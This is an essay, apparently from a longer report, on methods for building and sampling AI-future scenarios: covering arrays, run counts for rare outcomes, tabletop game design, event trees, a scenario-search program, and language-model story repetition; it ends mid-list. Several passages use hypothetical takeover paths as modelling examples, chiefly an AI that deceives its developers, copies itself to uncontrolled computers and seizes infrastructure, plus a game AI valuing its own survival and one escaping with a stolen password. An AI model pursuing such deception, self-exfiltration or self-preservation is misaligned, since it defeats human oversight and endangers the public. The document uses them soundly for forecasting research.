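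In this sample, longer leads also tend to go with smaller speedups, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. Researchers can generate a few thousand samples and keep one in which the factors are nearly uncorrelated and the runs are far apart. They should do this before seeing any results.

Each slice should carry the same share of the target weight, even if the slices differ in width. If half the weight is on leads of under six months, half of the slices should cover those leads. Shuffling each factor separately treats the factors as independent. If rapid automation tends to lengthen the lead, the sample needs to reproduce that correlation, or it will give too much weight to futures with a large speedup and a very short lead.

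Moallemi, Kwakkel and colleagues (2020), in *Exploratory modeling for analyzing coupled human-natural systems under uncertainty*, point out that studies of this kind usually vary only the numbers that go into a model, not its equations. Researchers can sample equations as well. In a forecast of AI's time horizon, for example, half the runs could use a constant doubling time and half a shrinking one. The earlier dispute over the *AI 2027* forecast showed that the choice between the two can matter more than the starting level.

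They also note that sampling can miss good plans when the researchers chose the candidate plans beforehand. An optimisation algorithm can search for better plans, or for the scenarios in which a given plan performs worst. The results of such a search, like stories written to reach a good ending, should be left out of any count of how often outcomes occur.

### Sobol sequences

With Latin hypercube sampling, the team must choose the number of runs in advance, because adding a sixth run to the example would change all the slices. A Sobol sequence is a fixed list of points in which later points fill the gaps between earlier ones. For a single factor, it starts with the middle of the range, then adds the two quarter points, then the eighths, so the team can stop when the money runs out or add more runs if the results are still unclear.

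The points are most even when their number is a power of two, such as 64 or 128. Short sequences can cover some pairs of factors poorly. For some problems, reordering the factors can greatly reduce the number of dimensions a sample effectively has to cover, according to *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* (2015). Researchers usually start with the factors they expect to be most influential.

### Six scenarios for nine questions

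When factors have only a few possible states, a covering array can guarantee that every pair of states from different factors appears in the sample. The American standards institute NIST gives the example of software, which often has too many possible configurations to test one by one. Testers instead choose a small set of configurations in which every pair of settings occurs at least once.

CFG's nine questions form 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of answers, which makes 144 combinations. One scenario answers all nine questions, so it covers 36 of them. Four scenarios would cover all 144 if they never repeated a combination, but with nine questions some repetition is unavoidable. The table in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives six scenarios as the minimum for nine yes-or-no questions. Five scenarios are enough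 for at most four questions.

Dwyer and Stevens (2022), in *Covering arrays*, give a recipe. Write down every column of six answers that begins with "no" and contains exactly three "yes" answers. There are ten such columns, so nine questions need all but one. The columns of the recipe are the rows of this table:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents do office tasks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
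| Automated research | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Alignment solved | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Government rivalry | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clear front-runner | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Narrow American lead | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| International agreement | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Powerful open-weight model | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
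| Good guardrails | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Every question has the answer "no" in scenario 1. Each has the answer "yes" in three of the other five scenarios, and since 3 + 3 is more than 5, any two questions must both be "yes" at least once. No two questions have the same three "yes" scenarios, so in some scenario the first is "yes" and the second "no", and in another the reverse is true. All four pairs of answers therefore occur for any two questions.

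Changing one answer at a time from a central case would take ten scenarios for the same nine questions and cover only 108 of the 144 pairs of answers, because no scenario would include two changes together.

A team that can run only five scenarios could drop any one from the table and still cover 132 pairs. *Partial Covering Arrays* (2016) studies such incomplete designs, which researchers proposed because full coverage can take so many runs.

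### Larger combinations

Six scenarios cannot cover every combination of three answers, because there are 672 combinations and each scenario contains 84, so six contain at most 504. According to Lawrence and colleagues, the minimum is 12 scenarios for combinations of three answers and 24 for combinations of four. For combinations of six, they could only narrow the minimum to between 96 and 108.

The exact minimum number of runs is generally hard to find. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, needed a computation of almost 512 days to help prove that, with 17 to 20 yes-or-no factors, 18 runs are the fewest that cover every combination of answers to any three factors. A study doesn't need a proven minimum, because even if 17 runs had been enough, 18 is still very few compared with the more than one million possible scenarios that 20 factors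 produce.

How many factors to combine depends on how many it takes to cause a surprise. Hiess and Kampel report that most software failures come from combinations of at most four to six input settings, depending on the use. Researchers learned this from records of real failures. Nobody has such records for transformative AI, so there is no comparable evidence that combining factors in pairs or triples is enough.

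A covering array also gives little information about frequency. In the table above, the answer to every question is "yes" in three of the six scenarios, whatever its target weight. Some pairs also occur in only one scenario, so a bad ending there could be due to any of that scenario's 36 pairs, a larger combination, or luck during play. The array is best for finding interactions to test with more runs.

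### When rules exclude some combinations

Consistency rules can break a covering array. If a team applied CFG's four rules to the six scenarios above, using the open-weight rule as CFG coded it, only scenarios 3 and 5 would remain. Scenario 1 has neither automated research nor a solution to alignment. Scenarios 2 and 6 have a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead without an agreement. Scenario 4 has government rivalry without automated research, among other violations. The two remaining scenarios contain only 66 pairs.

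The rules themselves forbid only three of the 144 pairs, so 141 are still possible. Covering these now takes seven scenarios, even though there are fewer pairs to cover. Whenever research is not automated, the rules require solved alignment and no rivalry. At least two scenarios must be of this kind to show both answers to the other questions, and the remaining four cannot supply all the missing pairs. This set of seven follows the rules and contains all 141:

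| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents do office tasks | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Automated research | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment solved | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Government rivalry | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Clear front-runner | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Narrow American lead | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
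| International agreement | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Powerful open-weight model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good guardrails | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A team should therefore apply its rules while building the array rather than deleting scenarios afterwards. If the rules exclude only impossible combinations, the team can also keep scenarios 1 and 4, which contain none.

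The same problem affects the other designs. If a team deletes forbidden runs from a Latin hypercube sample, some slices will be empty. With ordinary random sampling, the team can redraw until it gets a permitted combination, and the permitted starts keep their relative weights.

### How many runs it takes to see something rare

Suppose each run has a chance p of reaching a certain outcome. The chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep this below a chosen level α, the number of runs must be at least

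n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

A study needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, an outcome with 5% of the total weight, since n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4. The 5% could come from a starting condition with a weight of 10% that leads to the outcome half of the time.

| Weight of the outcome | Runs needed for 95% confidence | Chance that 5 runs find it | Chance that 43 runs find it |
|---|---|---|---|
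| 20% | 14 | 67% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 29 | 41% | 99% |
| 5% | 59 | 23% | 89% |
| 1% | 299 | 5% | 35% |

Several of the published sets, including those of CFG and the Government Office for Science, contain five scenarios. Even if five scenarios were a random sample, they would probably miss an outcome with a weight of 5%, which could be the one a government most needs to prepare for.

The rule gives the number of runs needed to see an outcome once, which is far fewer than the number needed to estimate how common it is. If the outcome occurs in one of 59 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its real share is from almost zero to about 9%.

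If an outcome never occurs in 43 random runs, its true share could still be as high as 6.7%, at 95% confidence. Even this weak limit would not apply to the 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, because the games were not drawn at random from a weighted list of starting conditions. They therefore provide little evidence about starting conditions the organisers never used.

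The games were not independent either, because the same three facilitators ran them all. Tabletop exercises often have this problem, since a small group usually writes the rules, recruits the players from its own network and decides what each move achieves. Players may have taken part before or heard how an earlier game ended. The organisers also improve the exercise as they go, so later games have different rules.

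Survey researchers have a formula for the information lost when results come in groups. They divide the number of results by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between two results in the same group. If the three facilitators had run equal numbers of games, m would be about 14.3. Nobody has measured r, but with a modest value of 0.1, the 43 games would be worth

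43 / (1 + 13.3 × 0.1) = 18 independent games.

An outcome absent from 18 independent games could still occur in up to 15% of games. New facilitators and groups of players would therefore improve such a study more than additional games with the same people.

### Drawing the start of a game at random

Organisers of games with human players can rarely run 59 of them, but they can still choose starting conditions at random. In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, the person playing the AI rolls dice to determine the AI's values. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing this role in an afternoon game with about a dozen people. His roll produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

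The dice stop the organisers from giving the friendlier AI to the group they expect to do better. But somebody still set the sampling weights for the AI's goals by deciding which values were on the list and how many rolls led to each. The pace of AI progress was fixed to match *AI 2027*, so even a hundred games with different AIs would not show what happens if progress is slower.

Organisers could draw other conditions the same way, such as the size of the American lead, the date play begins, or which government is worried about AI. They should draw before they recruit players or assign a facilitator, and record the result. Otherwise they may be tempted to draw again if the starting conditions look dull.

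Random draws can be lopsided in a small series of games. If a coin decides whether the American government is cautious in each of four games, there is a one in eight chance that all four will have the same kind of government. The organisers can instead write "cautious" on two cards and "not cautious" on two others, shuffle them, and deal one to each game. Latin hypercube sampling extends this method to several factors. A series of five games could use the five runs in the table above, once the organisers had checked for missing combinations, such as a long lead with a large speedup.

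### Matched pairs

To find out whether one condition changes the result, organisers can run games in pairs that differ only in that condition. Both games in a pair should have the same facilitator and similar groups of players, and a coin toss should decide which group gets which version. The two AI Futures games described earlier were not a matched pair, because they differed in more than one condition.

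If the outcome is either good or bad, only pairs whose two games end differently show which version does better. If the versions had the same effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability that all six of six such pairs would favour the same version is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 3%, compared with 6% for five pairs. A series therefore needs at least six of these pairs to pass the usual 5% test. If half of all pairs end differently, that takes about 12 pairs, or 24 games, and more if one of the six favours the other version.

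Organisers can learn more from each game by recording a graded outcome, such as how many months pass before people lose control. Letting the same people play both versions also removes differences between groups, but the players will learn from the first game, so half of the groups should play the versions in reverse order.

Giving each matched pair a different background avoids the problem of the missing corners, even though each pair changes only one factor. One pair might compare cautious and reckless governments when progress is slow and many companies compete, and the next might do so when progress is fast and one company leads. Similarly, for computer models, Saltelli and colleagues count a method that changes single factors as an exploration of the whole space if it does so from many different points. The pairs can also show whether caution helps in some backgrounds and hurts in others,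 though it would take more pairs to be sure.

### New starts or repeats

With a fixed number of games, organisers also have to decide whether to play each start once or to repeat some. The answer depends on the two parts of the variance introduced earlier, the variance between starts (B) and the average variance within a start (W). If the organisers draw s starts at random from a large space and play each one k times, the variance of their estimate of the overall share is

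B / s + W / (s × k).

The second part depends only on the total number of games, s × k, while the first shrinks with every new start. Using the earlier example, with B = 0.107 and W = 0.143, a budget of 12 games gives:

| Starts | Games per start | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 14 points |
| 4 | 3 | 20 points |
| 2 | 6 | 26 points |

New starts are therefore better for estimating a frequency, and usually for discovering new possibilities too. But a new start may take weeks to write. If preparing one takes c times as much work as playing a game, the best number of games per start is the square root of c × W / B. With c = 3, this is √(3 × 0.143 / 0.107) ≈ 2, so the organisers should play each start twice.

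Playing every start only once also leaves no way to separate luck from the effect of the start. Organisers who need to separate the two could play most starts once and a few twice. In a series of 20 games, for example, they could play 14 starts once and three twice, though this would give only a rough idea of how much luck matters.

The balance is different for language models and computer simulations, whose runs are easy to repeat. *The Prompt War* ran each situation 100 times, which shows how consistently the model decides to within about five percentage points. The same 12,800 runs could instead have covered all 8,192 combinations of 13 yes-or-no factors, with 4,608 runs left for repeats. That would measure the model's consistency in any one situation much less precisely, but would show the effects of six more conditions, which the experiment had to hold constant or leave out.

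## Generating different sequences of events

Sampling determines where each run starts, but two runs with the same start can go through the same events in different orders and end differently. A team that writes only one story for each start will miss these differences, however well it chose the starts.

### The same events in another order

Suppose an American company leads its Chinese rival by three months, and two events then happen in either order. The company automates its AI research, which would extend the lead to 12 months, and the two countries sign a treaty that obliges each side to share every later advance. If the treaty comes first, both sides benefit from automation and the lead stays at three months. If automation comes first, the treaty locks in a 12-month lead, and China has a much stronger reason to break it.

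The order of events can also determine whether an event happens. A government that is 12 months ahead may refuse to sign any agreement, much as the American side did in the "Optimal China" game.

The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of events. Six events, such as a treaty, the first inspection under it, automated AI research, superintelligence, the theft of a leading model, and a serious accident, can occur in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orders. Precedence rules remove some of these. The inspection can't come before the treaty, which rules out half of the orders and leaves 360. A rule that superintelligence comes only after automated AI research halves the number again, to 180.

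Each rule removes half of the remaining sequences because the two rules concern separate pairs of events. If the rules instead required the treaty to precede the inspection and the inspection to precede superintelligence, they would allow only one of the six possible orders of those three events, leaving 720 / 6 = 120 sequences.

Precedence rules are consistency filters, so they need the same care. The rule about inspections is true by definition, since an inspection under a treaty requires a treaty. But the rule about superintelligence is an assumption, because human researchers might find a much better algorithm before anyone automates their work.

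Nobody can play 180 tabletop games, but two sequences are enough to show every permitted order of any two events:

1. Treaty, inspection, automated research, superintelligence, theft, accident.
2. Accident, theft, automated research, superintelligence, treaty, inspection.

The rules fix the order of two of the 15 pairs of events, and the two sequences together show each of the other 13 pairs in both orders. This applies the idea behind covering arrays to the order of events. Covering every possible order of every three events takes at least six sequences, because the treaty, the theft and the accident can occur in six orders and each sequence shows only one.

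Organisers of a game can control when outside events such as the theft and the accident happen, but not when the players sign a treaty. For example, they can write the events on cards and assign each card to a random turn before play begins, so that the facilitator can't save the accident for the most exciting moment.

### Event trees and cut branches

An event tree shows the ways a run can unfold from one starting point. It splits wherever more than one thing could happen next, and each branch has a probability. As with the twelve-step story, multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of the whole path.

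Trees get too large to draw, so people cut the branches they consider unlikely. Suppose a tree has six two-way splits, which makes 64 paths. At each split, there is a 90% chance that things go as expected and a 10% chance of a surprise, such as a stolen model or a failed inspection.

| Surprises on the path | Number of paths | Chance of each path | Chance of all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 53.1% | 53.1% |
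| One | 6 | 5.9% | 35.4% |
| Two | 15 | 0.66% | 9.8% |
| Three or more | 42 | 0.07% or less | 1.6% |

A team that cuts every path with a probability below 1% removes 57 of the 64 paths, which together have a probability of 11.4%. If institutions can cope with one surprise but not with two, people lose control of AI on exactly these 57 paths. Pruning them then lowers the estimated probability of loss of control from 11.4% to zero, which reintroduces scenario selection bias even if the team sampled its starting conditions perfectly.

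A better method is to group the cut paths, keep their total probability, and run a few of them. The team could write up the seven likely paths and draw ten more from the other 57 in proportion to their probabilities. If all ten ended in loss of control, the team would know that the group added to the overall chance of that outcome, and roughly by how much.

The 10% in this example is invented, and the branch probabilities in a real tree are usually somebody's judgment. If one expert gives a branch 1% and another gives it 20%, anyone who cuts the branch sides with the first expert without telling the reader.

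### One scenario for each ending

Mustafa Abdelwahed, Joan Espasa and Felipe Meneguzzi, computer scientists at the universities of St Andrews and Aberdeen, avoid probabilities altogether. Their program searches every sequence of events that a set of rules allows, up to a maximum length, and returns one scenario for each distinct ending. *Polyscene*, their paper of October 2026, describes it in terms of a few components:

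- A state is a set of facts at one moment, such as whether two countries are at war.
- An action requires some facts to hold and changes others. It usually has an actor, and often a target. Events that nobody chooses, such as a drought, have no actor.
- Objectives are the facts that each actor wants to bring about, with weights for their importance.
- Drivers are the facts that define an ending. Two sequences that leave the drivers with the same values count as the same scenario.
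- The budget is the largest number of events a sequence may contain.

The program then discards sequences that would make a poor story. Each action must advance the actor's objectives, respond to something done to the actor, or prepare for a later action that does either. Every action after the first must also connect to an earlier one. An event that nobody chose must lead to a response. The sequence must also change something the client cares about and end differently from what the client expects.

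The paper's running example is a simplified version of the scenarios that Shell prepared before the 1973 oil embargo. With at most three events, the rules allow 14 sequences, including the one in which nothing happens, but only two remain. In one, war breaks out in the Middle East, the United States resupplies Israel, and the oil producers impose an embargo. In the other, the producers' cartel splits and the American economy grows.

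One discarded sequence has a war, then a split in the cartel, then economic growth. It fails because nobody responds to the war. Requiring a response makes for better stories, but it could remove an important kind of AI future, in which everyone ignores a clear warning from a serious accident.

With four events, the war can come before or after the split. Both sequences end with a divided cartel and a region at war, and the program returns only one of them. This keeps the set short but hides any effect of order that the drivers don't record. A team studying the treaty example could add a driver for whether the treaty came before automated research.

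### Predicting wars from January 2021

The main case study covers China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. These six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or at peace, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations. The countries can take 65 types of action, from public statements to military attacks, based on a standard classification of political events in the news. Each pair's relationship moves up or down a scale of four levels: neutral, tense, hostile and in conflict.

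The researchers set the starting state to 1 January 2021, using a week of machine-coded news reports together with tables of alliances, borders, sanctions and economic figures. With a limit of five events, the program reached eight endings. Five of the endings had one war and three had two. Five pairs of countries went to war in at least one ending: Iran–Israel, Iran–Ukraine, Iran–US, Russia–Ukraine and Russia–US.

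Three of those five pairs fought within the next five years. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Iran exchanged strikes with Israel in 2024 and 2025 and with the United States in June 2025. None of the ten pairs that the program left at peace went to war. A random choice of five of the 15 pairs would have included all three wars only 2% of the time.

However, much of this success came from the starting state. On 1 January 2021, three pairs were on the hostile rung and four were on the tense rung, according to the news data. All five pairs that the program put at war were among these seven.

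| Method | Pairs flagged | Wars included | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hostile pair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Every hostile or tense pair | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| The program, five events | 5 | 3 | 2 |

A reader of the starting state could therefore have identified all three wars without simulating anything. The search improved on the list of seven pairs by dropping two pairs, China–United States and Russia–Israel. Dropping two at random would have kept all three wars 29% of the time, so the improvement could easily be luck.

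The limit on the number of events also excluded many endings. There were five endings with a limit of four events, eight with five events, nine with six and 11 with seven. None of these endings has all three wars at once, although all three were under way for a few days in June 2025.

The sequences were less accurate than the endings. In the scenario for the war in Ukraine, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support, which is odd because Iran was hostile to Ukraine in the program's starting state. Ukraine then threatens Russia, which masses its forces and attacks. In the scenario where only Iran and the United States fight, Iran strikes first, whereas in June 2025 the United States did. The program keeps the first sequence it finds for each ending, so its results show that an ending is reachable, but not how it would probably come about.

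### Was there hindsight in the event list?

As precautions, the researchers used a classification of events from 2002, set the thresholds for tension using news from 2020, and used economic figures that predate the test. But they chose the six countries and wrote the rules for threats, mobilisations and attacks after the wars had started. Five of the six countries fought in at least one of the three wars.

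The choice of countries alone could have changed the score. The researchers used Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were at war in October 2020, to calibrate their thresholds, so both countries would have been natural choices for a study in January 2021. If the study had included them instead of Israel and Ukraine, the program could have found at most one of the three wars.

*Polyscene* presents the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test, which is fair. A proper test would fix the rules now, choose countries by a published criterion such as military spending, and compare the endings with actual events several years later.

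### The production stops it missed

The second case study is about how trouble on a shipping route could affect a manufacturer's stock of parts or a refiner's stock of crude oil. It covers the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal, the port of Baltimore and the Strait of Hormuz, again from January 2021 and with five events. Three drivers define an ending: whether the route is closed, whether ships divert, and whether the buyer stops production. The program found three endings for each route.

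The researchers count three of these 12 endings as having happened: the diversion of ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, the closure of the port of Baltimore after a ship hit a bridge in 2024, and a partial diversion at Panama during a drought. They exclude a fourth, the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021, because they had used it to set their thresholds. In the Panama scenario, a blockage sends ships around South America, but the shipping company Maersk actually moved cargo across Panama by rail. The program could not have generated that outcome because its list of events included no railway.

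The most serious miss was at Suez. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants because parts and materials were late, but none of the scenarios includes a stop in production. In the model, production can stop only after six other events: a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock. The researchers suggest that a larger budget could produce a stop, but the Suez set still had only three endings with seven events, so a stop must take at least eight.

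The budget limits the number of events, regardless of how long they last or how likely they are. A late delivery counts as one event whether the delay is short or long. In a study of AI, this would favour sudden futures. An AI might seize control in only three events, while governments, companies and armies might take 20 to hand over their decisions one by one. A budget of five would exclude the gradual future even if it were far more likely. Teams that use such a program should report the endings they get with several different budgets and try combining small steps into larger events.

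They would also have to write the events themselves. The researchers found the conflict study easier to build because a classification of political events already existed. For shipping, they had to assemble 17 types of action from five sources and decide the rules for each. A study of AI futures would probably resemble the shipping case.

### Importance splitting for rare outcomes

A team can estimate how often an outcome occurs from ordinary random runs, but not from a search for endings. Random runs take a long time when the outcome is rare. If it has a 0.1% chance of occurring in each run, the team needs 2,995 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

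Importance splitting divides the route to an outcome into stages and estimates the chance of each. Suppose an AI must deceive its developers, then copy itself to computers they don't control, before it can take over critical infrastructure. Suppose also that the first stage has a 10% chance, as does each later stage once the one before it has happened.

1. The team makes 1,000 runs from the beginning. In about 100, the AI deceives its developers. The team saves the state of each of these runs at that moment.
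2. It starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states. In about 100, the AI copies itself, and the team saves those states too.
3. It starts 1,000 runs from the new states. In about 100, the AI takes over the infrastructure.

The estimated probability of the takeover is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. The team now has about 100 examples of the takeover to study, whereas 3,000 ordinary runs would produce about three. If the chance of reaching the next stage is the same from every saved state, the typical error also falls from 58% of the true value to about 16%.

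A tenth of the runs in the last batch end in a takeover, which can mislead anyone who sees that batch alone. Its results have to be multiplied by the 1% chance of reaching the point where the batch starts. RAND's crisis exercises also begin partway through a sequence of events, but without an estimate of how likely the world is to reach that point.

The stages must also lie on every route to the outcome. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance that an AI takes over without copying itself. A team that counted only the three-stage route would report a 0.1% chance of takeover, when the total is 0.3%.

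The method works best with a computer model or a game between language models, which are easy to save and restart. In a tabletop exercise, organisers could record the position and give it to new players, but the method is unreliable with few games. With ten games per stage, there is a 35% chance that none reaches the end of the first stage. If only one does, all the later games continue from that one.

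### MAP-Elites: one run for each kind of outcome

MAP-Elites is a method for finding varied outcomes. The team divides possible outcomes into a grid and keeps the best run it has found for each cell. It then changes something in one of the saved runs, reruns the simulation and checks which cell the new outcome belongs in.

For AI futures, the grid could have three rows for who ends up in control (elected governments, one company, or an AI) and three columns for when superintelligence arrives (within two years, in two to ten years, or later). Judges score each run from 1 to 10 for how well its events fit together.

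Suppose the first run ends with governments in control and superintelligence after 12 years, and scores 6. The team stores it in the cell for that outcome. They then change one event so that a treaty collapses, and the new run ends with an AI in control after three years. That cell was empty, so they keep the run even though it scores only 4. Another change leads back to governments in control after 12 years, but with a score of 8, so the new run replaces the one that scored 6. The team would drop a run that reached the same cell with a score of 5.

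The team should keep the weak run in the second cell because a small change to it may lead to a cell that no change to the best run would reach. The number of filled cells, such as seven out of nine, is also a simple measure of how much of the space the runs cover. The team can continue until new runs stop filling empty cells.

An empty cell doesn't prove that an outcome is impossible, because MAP-Elites, unlike the exhaustive search in *Polyscene*, can miss an ending that the rules allow. But MAP-Elites works with any simulation that can produce runs, including one without a formal list of events. It keeps one run for each kind of outcome, however likely that outcome is, so its runs can't be used to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

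Scoring can reintroduce selection bias if the judges reward plausibility, because they will tend to keep the version of each outcome that they already expected. Scoring for contradictions instead would keep more of the unexpected versions.

It is unclear whether anyone has applied importance splitting or MAP-Elites to AI futures.

### Do language models keep writing the same story?

A language model can write a hundred event sequences in a few minutes. This is useful only if the sequences differ, and several studies suggest that they differ less than one would expect from so many.

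Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Two identical texts have a similarity of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

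Those figures are hard to interpret without a good comparison, because answers to one request share a topic and a format and so will look similar even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but less than the raw numbers suggest.

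Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and found that 80.5% compared time to a river. People often make the same comparison, so the models could be accurately reproducing human habits. Neither study had a human sample to test this.

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by models with stories by people. They took 44 writing prompts from an online forum, along with members' stories, and had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, write stories for the same prompts. Human judges then read a model's story and chose which of two other stories had the closer plot. When one was by a different model and the other by a person, the judges chose the model's story 91% of the time.

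An automated method compared stories from all ten models by choosing which of two candidates was more similar to a first story. When one candidate came from the same source as the first story, the method chose it 80% to 90% of the time for most models, but only 31% of the time for human writers. A model's stories therefore resemble one another far more than different people's stories do. Stories from one model were also closer to each other than to another model's, so using several models should add some variety, though less than a group of human writers would.

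Models can repeat even specific details across stories. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that 88.3% of 20,000 stories by four current models contained at least one of the same 11 words, mostly names, places and professions. Only about 4% of the stories in the data used for one model's later training contained any of these words, so their frequency in that data alone doesn't explain the repetition.

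*DraMaze* (2026), the most relevant study for sequences of events, had a model write 40-episode drama scripts and paused at several points to sample 32 possible next events. These events relied on fewer kinds of plot device as the scripts went on. Reminding the model of relevant past events did not prevent this and may have made it worse. The result comes from one model and a few scripts, but it suggests that a model asked to extend an event tree may explore the early branches better than the late ones.

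None of these experiments tested scenarios about AI. If the same patterns appear in AI scenarios, a large set could contain very little information. For example, 100 scenarios whose outcomes had a correlation of 0.5 would provide about as much information as two independent ones, according to the survey formula for grouped results.

### Which remedies help

D K and Hatzel report that telling the model what to avoid did not do much to make the stories more varied, and neither did raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random.

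Rewording the request can vary the language of a model's answers more than their content, which makes the answers seem more diverse than they are. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives, such as asking the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés, and all five made the answers more varied by most embedding measures. With the strongest two, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could have been chance.

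Showing the model its previous answers seems more promising. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, asked 20 models for ten answers to each request and counted how many were meaningfully different. A story with the same plot and new names did not count as different. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 distinct answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.8. Variety improved when the researchers kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for another. These models are now old, but the newer studies show that low variety is still a problem.

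Verbalized sampling means asking a model for several answers at once, each with a probability, and then drawing one at random using those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that human raters tend to prefer familiar text during training, so a model learns to give the most typical answer when asked for only one. Asking for a list with probabilities avoids this.

The probabilities may add little, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers together. On a set of simple questions, with up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the original verbalized-sampling prompt reached 78% coverage and the plain request reached 93%. Part of that gap came from where the instructions were placed. With the same placement, adding probabilities raised coverage by one percentage point in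 one case and lowered it by six in the other.

A team could ask a model for a single list of 20 possible next events, remove the duplicates, and sample from the rest using weights the team has chosen. It should not use the model's own probabilities as the weights, because they may reflect what is common in stories. The team should also sample the starting conditions and the order of outside events before the model begins to write, so that the model's tendencies affect only the links between them.

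A scenario team can check whether this has worked by measuring repetition. *Echoes in AI* (2025) does this by cutting a story off partway through, having a model continue it many times, and counting how often the same plot element recurs. The team can do the same from any event in its tree. If an AI escapes with a stolen password in 18 of 20 continuations, the team should ask for continuations without a stolen password. The 90% reflects the model's tendency to repeat itself, not how often a real AI would escape that way.

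## Finding what drives each outcome and choosing a few scenarios to publish

A team that varies its starting conditions and sequences of events may end up with thousands of runs, but few readers will look at more than a handful of scenarios. In a traditional workshop, people choose the scenarios first and then work out what happens in them. In exploratory modelling, researchers run a model under many combinations of assumptions, look at the outcomes, and then decide which futures to describe.

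This lets a team shorten its list of factors after it has results instead of before. CFG cut its 25 factors to nine before it had any results, so it had to judge in advance which ones would matter. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, argue that shortening the list this early loses interesting combinations. With a computer model, a team can vary all 25 factors and then see which ones made a difference. Somebody still chooses the original list, the ranges and the equations, so shortening the list later removes only one source of selection.

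Kwakkel (2017), in *The Exploratory Modeling Workbench*, recommends using models under deep uncertainty to find the combinations of assumptions that matter for a policy. He considers it highly misleading to use them for prediction under such uncertainty, so the model's results are not meant as a forecast.

### Testing a plan and revising it

Robust decision making is a procedure for improving a plan with exploratory modelling. A robust plan does reasonably well across a wide range of futures, compared with the alternatives, even if it isn't the best plan for any one of them. Robert Lempert of RAND, who helped develop the procedure, contrasts it with the usual "predict then act" approach, in which experts first agree on what the future will be like and then look for the best plan. As Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, explains, robust decision making begins with the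 plan:

1. Propose a plan and define success.
2. Run the plan in many different futures.
3. Describe the conditions under which it fails.
4. Revise the plan and run it again.

People who disagree about the future can follow these steps together because they don't have to accept each other's forecasts. Someone who expects slow progress in AI and someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 can agree that a plan fails if progress is fast. They may still disagree about how much to spend on preventing that failure.

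Lempert and his colleagues used the procedure to test a transport plan for the Sacramento region, which had goals for mobility, fairness and greenhouse gas emissions in 2035. Whether the plan met these goals depended mainly on the fuel efficiency of cars and on how much people changed their driving in response to its cost and to economic growth.

### An inspection plan that fails in 200 runs

Scenario discovery, which Benjamin Bryant and Lempert set out in a 2010 paper, is a method for the third step. The analyst marks every run in which the plan fails, and an algorithm looks for a simple set of conditions that holds in many of those runs and few others. No application to AI governance seems to have been published, so the following example is invented.

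A government plans to send inspectors into AI companies once AI starts to automate AI research. The inspections take six months to set up, and the plan fails if a company builds superintelligence before the inspectors finish checking its systems. The team simulates the plan in 1,000 futures that vary in five factors: how much AI speeds up research (by a factor of 1 to 11), the leading developer's lead (0 to 20 months), the number of leading developers, the inspectors' budget and the growth of computing power. The plan fails in 200 of the futures.

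The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which works like this:

1. Start with a box that contains every run.
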